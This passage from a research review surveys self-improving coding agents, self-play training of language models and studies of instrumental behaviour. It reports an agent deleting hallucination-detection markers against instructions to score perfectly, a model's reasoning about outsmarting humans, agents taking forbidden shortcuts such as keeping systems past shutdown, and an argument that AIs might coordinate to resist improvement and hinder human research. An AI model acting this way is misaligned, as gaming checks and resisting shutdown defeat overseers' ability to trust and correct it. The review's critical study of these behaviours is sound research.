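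The skill that carried over to Polyglot counts as surplus capability under this report's definition, because nothing in the SWE-bench run rewarded it. The agents gained it as a by-product of working on SWE-bench, without giving anything up.

### A perfect score without a solution

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the language model from faking tool use. When its input got very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result, such as a set of passing tests, without using the tool. They had the scaffold record special markers whenever the model really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant that the tool use was fabricated.

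One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The detector then found nothing, although the model could still fake its tool calls. Another agent made real progress on the problem but scored 1.67.

The agents could not see the detection code while modifying themselves. When they could, this kind of cheating was more common.

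Requiring proofs would not have prevented this. A Gödel machine whose utility function was the detector's score could prove that removing the markers was an improvement, because its proofs guard against mistakes about how to raise the score but not against a badly chosen score.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving its own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that coding scores poorly predict how much an agent's descendants will improve. Its method therefore chooses parents by the results of their whole clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants.

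Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks, but its children solve only 6 of 20. Agent B solves 8 of 20, and its children solve 16 of 20. Pooling each agent's results with its children's gives A's clade 18 out of 40 and B's clade 24 out of 40, so the Huxley machine would usually modify B. The choice is partly random, which gives agents with few results more of a chance.

The paper also shows that, under certain assumptions, a system given the true value of every clade could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The actual system has to estimate those values from a limited number of tests, so it isn't guaranteed to match them.

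Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep Huxley's way of choosing parents but give the agent more evidence when it modifies itself. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel machine can also show it:

- its own attempts at two different tasks, which may reveal a recurring weakness
- another lineage's attempt at the task it failed, which may reveal a better approach

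The agent has to work out what the agent from the other lineage did differently and adapt that to its own scaffold, rather than copy the other agent's code.

Liu and colleagues compared the two machines using the same language model and the same number of tests and modifications. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, Huxley raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3% and Mendel raised it to 78.3%, a difference of three tasks. The gap was larger on Polyglot, where Huxley raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9% and Mendel raised it to 93.2%. Mendel's score fell to 74.6% without comparisons between lineages and to 79.7% without comparisons between tasks.

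They then took the agents developed on Polyglot and tested them, without further changes, on two other sets of programming tasks:

| Test | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder projects) | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Almost none of Huxley's large gain on Polyglot therefore carried over elsewhere. Its SWE-bench agent did work with two other language models, raising the average score from 47.5% to 65.0%, while Mendel's reached 70.8%. Liu and colleagues could do only a few independent runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. Even so, choosing parents by how well their descendants perform does not guarantee general skill, because the descendants are still tested on the same benchmark.

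### Improving the part that improves

In the Darwin machine, the step that proposes improvements is fixed and written for coding. Better coding helps an agent carry out the proposals, but getting better at a task in another field, such as writing poetry, does not help it edit its own code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address this by putting two agents into one editable program. The task agent carries out the tasks, and the meta agent modifies the program, including its own code. The researchers kept the Darwin machine's archive and tested the system on several kinds of task.

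On Polyglot, the hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin machine. In another experiment, they learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers and to design reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. Their median accuracy on new papers rose from 0 to 71%, but the first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the rise exaggerates the improvement. The original Darwin machine had a median of zero on both tasks. A version that the researchers adapted by hand reached 59% on papers and was not significantly worse than the hyperagents on either task.

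The most informative test used a field the hyperagents had not worked in, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues froze each meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to improve a task agent that scored zero:

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

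Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the earlier runs had produced an ability to improve programs that was useful in a new field. This is stronger evidence of better self-improvement than a rising benchmark score. But the advantage shrank in longer runs, so earlier experience seems mainly to have saved time. When the meta agents could also keep modifying themselves for 200 cycles, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, which was not a significant difference.

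Some of the hyperagents kept notes on which changes had worked and which had gone too far. One wrote a program to track its own scores, including the calculation

trend = average of the last 5 scores − average of the 5 before

This is signed learning progress, measured much as CURIOUS measures it. The hyperagent calculated it to help decide what to change next, but received no reward for a rising trend.

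### Do these agents want to improve?

A Gödel machine uses its own utility function to choose how to improve itself. If "wanting" means only this, the machine wants to improve whenever improvement serves its goal.

The Darwin, Huxley and Mendel machines work more like animal breeding. A breeder can produce faster greyhounds by choosing the fastest as parents, and the dogs don't need to have that goal. In these systems, an outer program that the agents cannot modify picks the parents, runs the tests and keeps the archive. The language model inside each agent has already been trained, so it never receives the score as a reward. It changes the agent's code because the system gives it that task. Once an agent has a perfect score, the Darwin machine no longer chooses it as a parent, so improvement along that line ends, whatever the agent might prefer.

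The outer judge has sometimes been a person. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a 1980s program that modified its own problem-solving rules but depended heavily for its success on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

Selection might change what coding agents are inclined to do, as breeding can with animals. Huxley's rule favours agents whose descendants do well, so it could favour a scaffold that prompts the model to keep looking for improvements. The hyperagents' notes and score trackers could be an early step towards this, but their meta agents were instructed to modify the code and may have kept records only because doing so helped them follow that instruction.

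A better test would give an evolved agent an ordinary task and a limited budget, with no instruction to improve itself. If it used part of the budget to work on its own code only when this raised its score, the improvement would be instrumental. If it kept doing so even when this lowered its score, that would be evidence that selection had built in a drive to improve.

Agents may later be allowed to change the outer program. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the hyperagents from changing how the system chose parents or scored results, but they also report preliminary work in which agents improve the rule for choosing parents. Letting agents rewrite the tests as well would give them more control over their own development, but also an easier way to raise their scores than getting better. One agent had already found such a way when it deleted the markers.

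## Language models that set their own problems

The coding agents named after the Gödel machine rewrite the code around a language model but don't change the model itself. A model can also improve by training on problems it writes for itself, but this training needs a way to reward good problems. Measuring how much the model learns from each problem takes a lot of computation, so the best-known systems reward problems of a suitable difficulty instead.

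### One model in two roles

Reinforcement learning has made language models better at reasoning by rewarding correct final answers, usually on problems that people have collected. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model writes programming problems as the proposer and attempts them as the solver, without any collected problems. Python runs the code to check the answers.

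Each problem comes from a program, an input and the resulting output. If the program sorts lists, for example, the input might be [3, 1, 2] and the output [1, 2, 3]. The solver sees only part of this and has to supply the rest:

- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that makes the program produce a given output.
- **Induction:** write the program from a short description and some examples. Other examples, which the solver has not seen, test the result.

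Training repeats a cycle:

1. Show the model some of its earlier problems and ask for a different one.
2. Run the proposed program, and reject it if it crashes, uses certain risky software packages or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. Have the solver attempt the problem several times.
4. Reward both roles and update the model.

The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format.

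### Rewarding difficulty

Let s be the share of the solver's attempts that are correct. For a valid problem, the proposer earns

reward = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1

reward = 0, if s is exactly 0 or 1

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use two copies of a model, which take turns to train. The problems are mostly mathematical, and no program checks the answers. Instead, the solver's most common answer counts as correct. The proposer earns

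reward = 1 − 2 × |s − 1/2|

where s is now the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The proposer also pays a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.

The two formulas rank problems differently. If the most common answer is always the right one when the solver succeeds at least half the time, and no two wrong answers agree, the rewards are:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
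| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but it is highest for the hardest problem the solver ever gets right. R-Zero's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers agree, just as p(1 − p) is highest when p is one half. But because it depends on agreement, it can also reward the proposer for a problem the solver never gets right. If all eight answers are wrong, but four happen to be the same and the others differ, the proposer receives the maximum reward of 1.

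Both papers treat difficulty as a sign of how much the solver could learn. Zhao and colleagues even define their proposer's reward as the improvement they expect from training on the problem. But neither formula compares the solver before and after training, so neither shows whether practice is helping. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly objects that, when the aim is to teach a model to use tools, R-Zero's reward measures how confused the solver is rather than whether the problem would teach it anything about tools.

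In Absolute Zero, one model earns rewards for both proposing and solving problems. Training compares each reward only with others for the same role and type of problem, so a wrong answer counts against the solver even if it raises the proposer's reward. This counters the model's apparent incentive to fail on purpose and keep its problems difficult.

### What code problems taught the models

Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The general version gained 10.9 percentage points on a set of mathematics tests, and the version specialized for code gained 15.2, although both were trained only on programming problems. Models that other researchers had trained on human-made coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics.

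Larger coding models gained more overall:

| Model size | Gain in code | Gain in mathematics | Overall gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion parameters | 3.7 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 5.0 | 15.2 | 10.2 |
| 14 billion parameters | 3.6 | 22.8 | 13.2 |

The gains grow with model size in mathematics but not in code. A different model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2 points overall.

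Rewarding the proposer for the difficulty of its problems accounted for only about a fifth of the improvement. The general 7-billion-parameter model's overall score rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method. When Zhao and colleagues let the model write problems without rewarding it for them, it still reached 45.4. Showing the proposer its earlier problems mattered more, since removing them from its instructions lowered the score to 43.8.

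*CompassPlay* repeated the comparison with the coding model. Rewarding difficulty raised the average code score from 55.0 to 56.9, but the mathematics score was 47.7 with the reward and 48.0 without it. The version without the reward was run only once, so the small difference in mathematics means little.

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) replaced Absolute Zero's reward with one that peaks at a success rate of one half. This lowered accuracy on their validation problems by 2%. They suggest that R-Zero's gains come from other parts of its design.

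### The base-model limit

A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably finds solutions it could already produce. One way to tell these apart is to give the model many attempts and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%. With 128 attempts, however, the original model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 92% chance of solving B, so it would average 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

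Chae and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they compared Absolute Zero models with the models they started from. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts, while the original models did better when allowed many. The second difference was not statistically significant, so the trained models may still have been able to solve everything the originals could, but there was no sign that they could solve problems the originals could not.

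Chae and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a limit, which is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model produces and so cannot strengthen a solution with zero probability. This rules out very little, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. In practice, though, training will probably never sample a solution with a one-in-a-billion chance. Practising easier problems first could raise that chance step by step, which is the purpose of a curriculum, so the practical limit depends on which problems the model practises.

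### Is the mathematical skill surplus?

Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics count as surplus capability, since nothing in training rewarded mathematics. Huang and colleagues report a similar effect with R-Zero, where three rounds of self-play in mathematics raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on general reasoning by 3.81 points.

But there is no evidence that either model sought this extra ability. Absolute Zero's proposer was not rewarded for posing problems that would help with mathematics, and the model gave up no reward to improve at it. The gains were a by-product of learning to reason about code. Zhao and colleagues chose code partly because earlier work suggested that it improves reasoning, so they wanted this skill even though the training did not reward it.

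The size of the surplus also depends on the results for many attempts. If the original model could already solve the same mathematics problems when given enough attempts, training on code mostly made an existing ability easier to use. That is still useful to anyone who wants a correct answer on the first attempt, but it is a smaller change than acquiring mathematical knowledge from programming problems.

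### Rewarding measured improvement

A proposer can instead earn reward for how much the solver actually improves. Matiisen and colleagues' Teacher earned reward this way for choosing among existing tasks, and *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) rewarded a teaching policy for each change in a student's performance. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a language model that writes the problems.

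Their system, SOAR, starts with mathematics problems that a 3-billion Llama model failed in all 128 attempts. Training directly on these problems achieves little, since the solver almost never earns a reward. SOAR therefore uses two copies of the model:

1. The proposer writes 64 questions and answers, without seeing the hard problems.
2. The solver trains on them for ten steps.
3. The system tests the solver on a sample of 64 hard problems.
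4. The proposer earns the solver's accuracy after training minus its accuracy before.

If the solver goes from one correct answer to three, the reward is 2/64, or about 0.03. To reduce the effect of luck, the system trains several solvers on the same questions and averages the results.

The solver then returns to its earlier weights, so the proposer can earn reward for the same improvement again. Once the average reward over three rounds passes 0.01, the system keeps the best solver and measures later progress against it. This threshold is low, equivalent to less than one extra correct answer in 64, but no run passed it more than four times.

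On held-out hard problems from MATH, training with the self-written questions raised pass@1 fourfold and pass@32 twofold. On those from HARP, it raised pass@1 twofold and pass@32 1.5-fold. The questions also helped with a third set of problems that had played no part in the proposer's reward. Sundaram and colleagues found that this reward worked better than rewards based on signals such as learnability, and avoided the collapse in variety that those signals often caused.

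The questions helped even though most of the proposer's answers were wrong. The structure and difficulty of the questions mattered more than the accuracy of the answers, so a model may be able to write useful practice for problems it cannot solve. These results suggest that the base-model limit is less strict than 128 failed attempts might imply, although Sundaram and colleagues' interpretation is that the questions drew out knowledge the model already had.

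Unlike Absolute Zero, SOAR needs a set of hard problems with known answers and has to train solvers just to calculate a reward. *CompassPlay* rebuilt SOAR for coding and found that 20 steps took 109 hours of processor time, while 200 steps of its own method took 95 hours and produced better results. However, it ran its version of SOAR only once.

*CompassPlay* estimates improvement without the extra training. For any problem with a known solution, one can calculate the small change to the solver's weights that would most quickly reduce its error. Let g be this change for a proposed problem and h the average change for a set of reference problems. A small training step of size η on the proposed problem reduces the error on the reference problems by about

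η × |g| × |h| × cos(angle between g and h)

*CompassPlay* uses only the cosine as the reward, because a large g could raise the full score without pointing in a more useful direction. Suppose the solver solves each of two problems half the time, and their angles are 60 and 90 degrees. The first problem earns 0.5 and the second earns 0, whereas a reward for difficulty would score them equally.

With 32 mathematics problems as the reference set, *CompassPlay* scored 1.5 points higher on code and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than training with Absolute Zero's reward. The solver still practised only code, but the proposer now earned reward for code problems expected to help with mathematics, so the extra mathematical skill was part of what the system rewarded.

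A proposer can also exploit this reward if it sees the reference problem. In a separate experiment on theorem proving, the system showed the proposer a theorem and then used that theorem's proof as the reference. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were close copies, many with only the names changed. With a reward for difficulty, that share had fallen below 1% by round 40. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the copying.

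### Why R-Zero stalls

Gains from rewarding difficulty can also fade over longer runs. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained R-Zero for five rounds. The average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. An 8-billion-parameter model also peaked early, but its score fell less.

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to repeated questions. R-Zero penalizes questions that share wording with others in the same batch. This penalty fell during training, which made the questions appear more varied. But the proposer had no record of earlier rounds, and the share of questions that repeated earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%, as judged by another language model.

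Questions that are worded differently can also require the same method, such as one about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits and another about cars and wheels. R-Diverse therefore translates each question into a short program, replaces details such as "rabbits" with general variables, and compares the programs. It penalizes questions that are similar to others from the current round or earlier ones. The solver also practises some old questions to reduce forgetting.

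With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for all five rounds and reached 52.6, though the share of repeated questions fell only from 59% to 53%. Removing both the penalty for similarity to earlier rounds and the practice on old questions lowered the score to 49.6, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it to 50.5.

R-Diverse kept R-Zero's reward for difficulty, and its proposer still wrote questions that the current solver answered correctly about half the time. A solver trained on questions of this difficulty can therefore either get worse or improve steadily. What the questions require the solver to learn seems to matter more than their difficulty.

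### When there is little left to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They argue that a model that keeps producing data for itself will stall unless the data contains more for it to learn in each round.

A model can learn new skills from problems built entirely from what it already knows, because some problems are easier to set than to solve. For example, multiplying 61 by 89 to get 5,429 is easier than finding those two factors from the answer. Similarly, in Absolute Zero's abduction problems, the proposer chooses an input and Python calculates the output, but the solver has to work backwards from the output.

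Liu and colleagues use a recent quantity called epiplexity to measure how much can be learned from data. The shortest description of the data consists of the rules a learner can extract and the details it still cannot predict, and epiplexity is the length of the rules. It is almost zero for a page containing only the digit 7, because the rule is so short, and for a page of coin tosses, because there is no rule to find. Epiplexity also depends on the learner, since a pattern that a large model can detect may look random to a small one.

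In practice, they estimate it by training a model on the data and adding up

error on each batch before training on it − error of the finished model on that batch

Suppose the errors on four batches, each measured before the model trains on that batch, are 5, 3, 2 and 2, and the finished model's error on each is 2. The differences add up to 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4. For random data, the errors might stay at 5 throughout, giving a total of 0. The estimate is thus a form of learning progress in prediction, related to the one Hou and colleagues used as a reward, but here it serves only as a measurement.

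Liu and colleagues applied this measure to self-play on Absolute Zero's three kinds of problem. Induction problems contained much more learnable information than the other two kinds. Over repeated rounds, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply and did not grow. It rose with the solver's size at first and then fell, perhaps because the largest models memorized the data.

They recommend updating the proposer and the checker as the solver improves, giving the model more capacity over time, and letting it look for outside information. They diagnose the problem with small experiments but do not test these remedies. They also acknowledge that the measure is new and that learnable information may not be useful. For example, a model could learn a lot about the style of its own programs without getting better at programming.

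### A limit on guaranteed improvement

Improvement can also level off when the questions come from outside. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, study a model that answers a fixed supply of questions, keeps the answers that pass a check, and trains on them. A better model produces more correct answers, which gives it more training data for the next round. Leaving out some small corrections, their guarantee has the form

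accuracy next round ≥ 1 − k / √(accuracy now)

where k gets smaller as the number of questions per round grows.

With k = 0.2, a model that starts at 30% has a guaranteed accuracy of 63% after one round, then 75%, then 77%, where it stays. A model that starts at 4% has a guaranteed accuracy of zero after one round, because it produces too few correct answers to learn from. More questions raise the limit but do not remove it. With four times as many, k falls to 0.1 and the guaranteed accuracy levels off at about 89%.

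The theory also gives a better guarantee for moving from easy questions to hard ones than for using a fixed mixture, if the difficulty rises in moderate steps, the model is good enough at the start, and each round has enough questions.

This is a limit on what the theory guarantees, and a real model could do better. The theory also cannot explain R-Zero's decline, because it describes levelling off and assumes a reliable check that removes wrong answers, which R-Zero lacks.

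### Systems that improve for longer

R-Zero relies on the solver to judge its own answers. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate judge that scores answers and trains along with the other two roles. The judge also lets the system practise tasks with no single correct answer, such as creative writing.

J-Zero rewards its proposer more when the judge gives the solver's answers low scores, so the proposer could raise its reward by setting tasks that are impossible to do well. To limit the harm, the system trains the solver only on tasks where the judge's scores vary most between attempts.

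The judge could not improve by learning from its own scores, so Chu and colleagues gave it pairs of answers in which they expected one to be better. In some pairs, the solver's answer should be better than the proposer's, because only the solver was trained to answer well. In others, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of the task should be better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

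An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, checked these assumptions. It rated the solver's answer above the proposer's in 88% of cases at first and about 66% later. It rated the assembled answer higher in 21% of cases in the first round, more than half from the fourth round on, and eventually 70% to 80%. By this standard, most of the labels on the second kind of pair were wrong for the first three rounds. These pairs still helped overall, since removing them lowered the final score by 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 for removing the first kind.

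J-Zero improved through all ten rounds of training with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers, and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. In the same comparison, R-Zero peaked after two rounds. A version of J-Zero with a fixed judge kept up for about three rounds and then levelled off. Since only the judge differed, this is good evidence that the fixed judge was limiting further improvement.

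J-Zero's judge, however, began as an existing reward model that had already learned from other people's data, so the system did not start entirely from nothing. Ten rounds is a clear advance on two or three, but each round has only 15 training steps for the solver. Chu and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how long the gains would last in much larger ones.

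Some newer systems use more outside help. *SWE-growth* (2026) trains a software agent on problems that a separate teacher model solves more often than the agent does. This gap in success rates is similar to the regret that PAIRED's adversary is rewarded for. Starting from 101 reported software problems, the agent reached 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro. But the gap disappears once the agent catches up with its teacher, and the method can skip problems that the teacher fails but the agent could learn to solve another way. Each model gets only four or eight attempts at a problem, so one lucky result can decide whether the problem qualifies.

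### One worrying chain of thought

While working on a problem, the Llama model that Zhao and colleagues trained with Absolute Zero wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This sounds more like a desire for power than a by-product of practice. The researchers called it an "uh-oh moment" and said they had seen several worrying passages from this model, but they printed only one.

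A model trained this way can produce such text, which is a good reason to monitor its reasoning as well as its answers. Self-play may not have caused the text, though. It could have come from the human writing that language models learn from, which includes stories about machines that outwit people. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the original Llama model wrote similar things. They also do not describe the model acting on the stated aim, for example by writing problems that would help it deceive someone.

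A useful experiment would compare how often such passages appear in the output of the original model, a model trained on human-made problems, and two Absolute Zero models, one with a reward for the proposer and one without. If they became more common only when the proposer received a reward, that would suggest that rewarding a model for challenging itself affects more than its skill.

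## Language-model agents that are not rewarded for improving

Researchers can watch language-model agents in runs where nothing scores their improvement. If the agents still seek surplus capability, a reward for competence or progress cannot be what produces the tendency. These agents are an imperfect comparison case because developers have already trained the models, partly with rewards for completing tasks.

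### Thirty hours without a task

The island agents that Cloos and colleagues studied had no task, score or condition for success. In the main runs, each agent was the coding assistant Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. It read the state of the island as text and sent commands such as jump, place and throw. Every hour, the researchers reset the island and cleared the assistant's conversation but kept its files, including a log of past events and a file of techniques and knowledge. Whenever the assistant stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted.

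One language model labelled the activities in each transcript, and another scored them for four signs of play: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and activity pursued for its own sake. All three Claude models in this comparison showed these signs, and Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three.

Some of the play looked like a pursuit of skill. Agents often returned to high places to beat their own height records. One agent celebrated juggling a cube for 50 cycles, then checked and found that it had grabbed the cube again before the cube really flew. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules, although nobody would have penalized it for keeping the false record.

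Other behaviour did not fit this description. Some agents rested between activities, replying with a single full stop each time they were prompted to continue. The agent that mostly laid out patterns kept choosing shapes it had not made before, which added variety but probably little skill.

The instructions may have encouraged exploration, since they described the agent as curious, easily bored and fond of learning. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more Claude agents without that description and saw no clear difference in their range of activities. These agents were under no pressure to learn any particular skill, but they still had the memory files, which came with instructions to record useful techniques for their future selves.

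The model made more difference. Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 had the full description of a curious character but took up far fewer activities than the Claude agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower. So the description was neither necessary for Claude's exploration nor enough to produce the same range in the other models. The difference presumably comes from how developers trained the models or from the coding software used with them.

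### What the agents learned by playing

The benefit of experience varied between the four tasks that followed the 30 hours. Each group had 13 agents, with an hour for each task:

| Task | Experienced agents | New agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Put objects on the highest peak | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto that peak without climbing | 10 of 13 | Fewer than half |
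| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The island has only enough blocks for two five-block towers, so building more requires making blocks by throwing the rock hard. When the researchers erased one agent's notes about this technique, it went from building an average of six towers to two.

Six agents discovered the mid-air throw. The island's designers did not know it was possible, because a coding model had added the rule that allowed it while writing the simulator. Erasing the technique from one agent's notes increased the time that agent took to land a block on the peak from 60 seconds to 19 minutes.

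The notes could also prevent learning. The agent that never climbed a platform had recorded as a verified fact that jumping was useless for climbing and had advised its future self not to waste time trying.

These agents therefore gained surplus capability without being rewarded for competence during the run. But like agents pretrained without a task, they did not give up any task reward to get it.

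### When agents take shortcuts

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models seven office tasks, such as managing a computing budget. Each task had an approved route and a shortcut, such as taking resources without approval or keeping a system running past its planned shutdown. The researchers tested every model on every task under eight variations of the conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs.

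The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The reported differences between conditions imply these counts:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
| --- | --- |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| The same, with the task described as critical | 4 |
| The same as the first, with vague rules | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
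| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

The 5.1% figure is not a rate of disobedience, because the shortcut was permitted in 18 of the 86 cases. The most informative comparison is between the two conditions that permitted the shortcut. Agents almost never took it when it did not help, as we would expect if they valued it only as a means to finish the job.

The behaviour varied greatly between models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues checked the records of all 86 cases and judged that in 83 the agent took the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the approved route first. This looks more like persistence at the assigned task than a general tendency to acquire resources.

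Shortcut-taking was also fairly easy to reduce. In a follow-up that blocked the approved route, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy lowered this to 4 of 18.

### How instrumental reasoning changed during training

Training on task rewards may gradually make such behaviour more common. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested for this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, using OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions saved during its later training. They gave 16 versions the same 76 scenarios, and each version only described what it would do. A second language model judged whether each answer contained instrumental reasoning, such as a plan to avoid shutdown or deceive someone.

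| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

Reinforcement learning here rewards answers that a program can check, for example in mathematics or coding. Alparslan and colleagues report that the rate rose early in this stage and then fell. The early rise is doubtful, because the rate went from 34.2% just before the peak to 38.2% at the next version they tested, a difference of only about three answers at 1.3 points each. Most of the increase had already happened during preference training.

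The later fall is better supported. Between the first and last versions, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental reasoning and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

The exact rates are uncertain. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, and on only 55% at the peak. The researchers also limited the length of answers, so if later versions reasoned longer, some answers might have been cut off before they reached a plan, which would exaggerate the fall. Still, the results give no sign that longer training on task rewards steadily strengthened instrumental reasoning in these models.

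### How close these tests come to the pursuit of ability

Both studies mainly concern instrumental goals other than self-improvement. The scenarios given to OLMo-3 cover avoiding shutdown, breaking into computer systems, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception, but not becoming more capable.

Two of the seven jobs in *Instrumental Choices* come closer to testing self-improvement. In one, an agent could secretly keep notes for later sessions, which might preserve knowledge it would otherwise lose. In the other, it could protect a machine-learning run from shutdown, but doing so served to complete the assigned job rather than improve the agent. Three other jobs produced 73 of the 86 shortcuts, so these two could account for at most 13. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compare their work with eight earlier tests, none of which focuses on self-improvement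 either, but their list is not exhaustive.

Their two permitted conditions suggest how to build such a test. An agent could be allowed to practise a skill during an ordinary job, and the skill would be useful in one version and useless in the other. The telling result would be an agent that kept practising the useless skill even though this left too little time for the job.

### Why a capable AI might refuse to improve

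Omohundro expected a capable agent to check changes to itself carefully and then make the useful ones. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that it would often refuse to improve itself, because the improved system might not share its goals. He claims that such an AI would have reason to fear more capable systems, that it would probably recognize the danger before it could remove it, and that a group of such AIs could resist pressure to improve.

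The first claim depends on the difference between what training rewards and what an agent learns to value. Suppose people reward an AI for making paper clips. It always makes them by bending wire and comes to value bending. It then uses the same reward to train a more capable successor, which discovers that casting metal is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but in the first AI's view, it wastes metal that could have been bent.

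Researchers have seen simple versions of this mismatch. Salib cites an agent rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting all of them was a good strategy. When researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected every key before opening the last chest.

An AI could not easily avoid the problem by copying its learned goal into the successor, because it would first have to find that goal among billions of parameters. Even an exact copy of the AI might become a rival. If both want to be the one that bends the metal, they will compete.

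### Which ability comes first

Salib's second claim depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving itself, and making sure that an improved version keeps its goals. There are six possible orders:

| Order | Expected behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Recognize, improve, keep goals | Waits until it can keep its goals |
| Recognize, keep goals, improve | Waits until it can do both |
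| Improve, recognize, keep goals | Starts improving, then pauses |
| Improve, keep goals, recognize | Improves without a pause |
| Keep goals first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

He considers the first order by far the most likely. Recognizing the danger requires an AI to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Deliberate self-improvement requires that understanding plus expertise in machine learning. Keeping goals intact seems hardest, because there are probably many more ways to build a capable system than to build one with exactly the right goals.

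Salib argues that it would be good for people if that last assumption were wrong. An AI that could easily preserve its goals might improve very quickly, but it would probably also be easy for people to give AIs the goals they wanted.

Salib predicts that AI progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision is left to AIs. Progress beyond that level would not necessarily refute this, because people might keep improving the systems. His use of GPT-4 as evidence is weaker. GPT-4 could explain why an AI should fear its successor, but a model can explain an argument without acting on it. The coding agents named after the Gödel machine edited their own code because the system instructed them to, regardless of what risks their models could have described.

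The third claim addresses the worry that competition would force AIs to improve even if each preferred not to. Salib suggests that AIs might coordinate better than people by reading each other's code or by predicting the choices of exact copies. There might also be very few of them at first. But people could keep building new systems, so the AIs would have to hinder human research too. Their refusal to improve themselves would then be less reassuring than it first appears.

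### A model in which only power is dangerous

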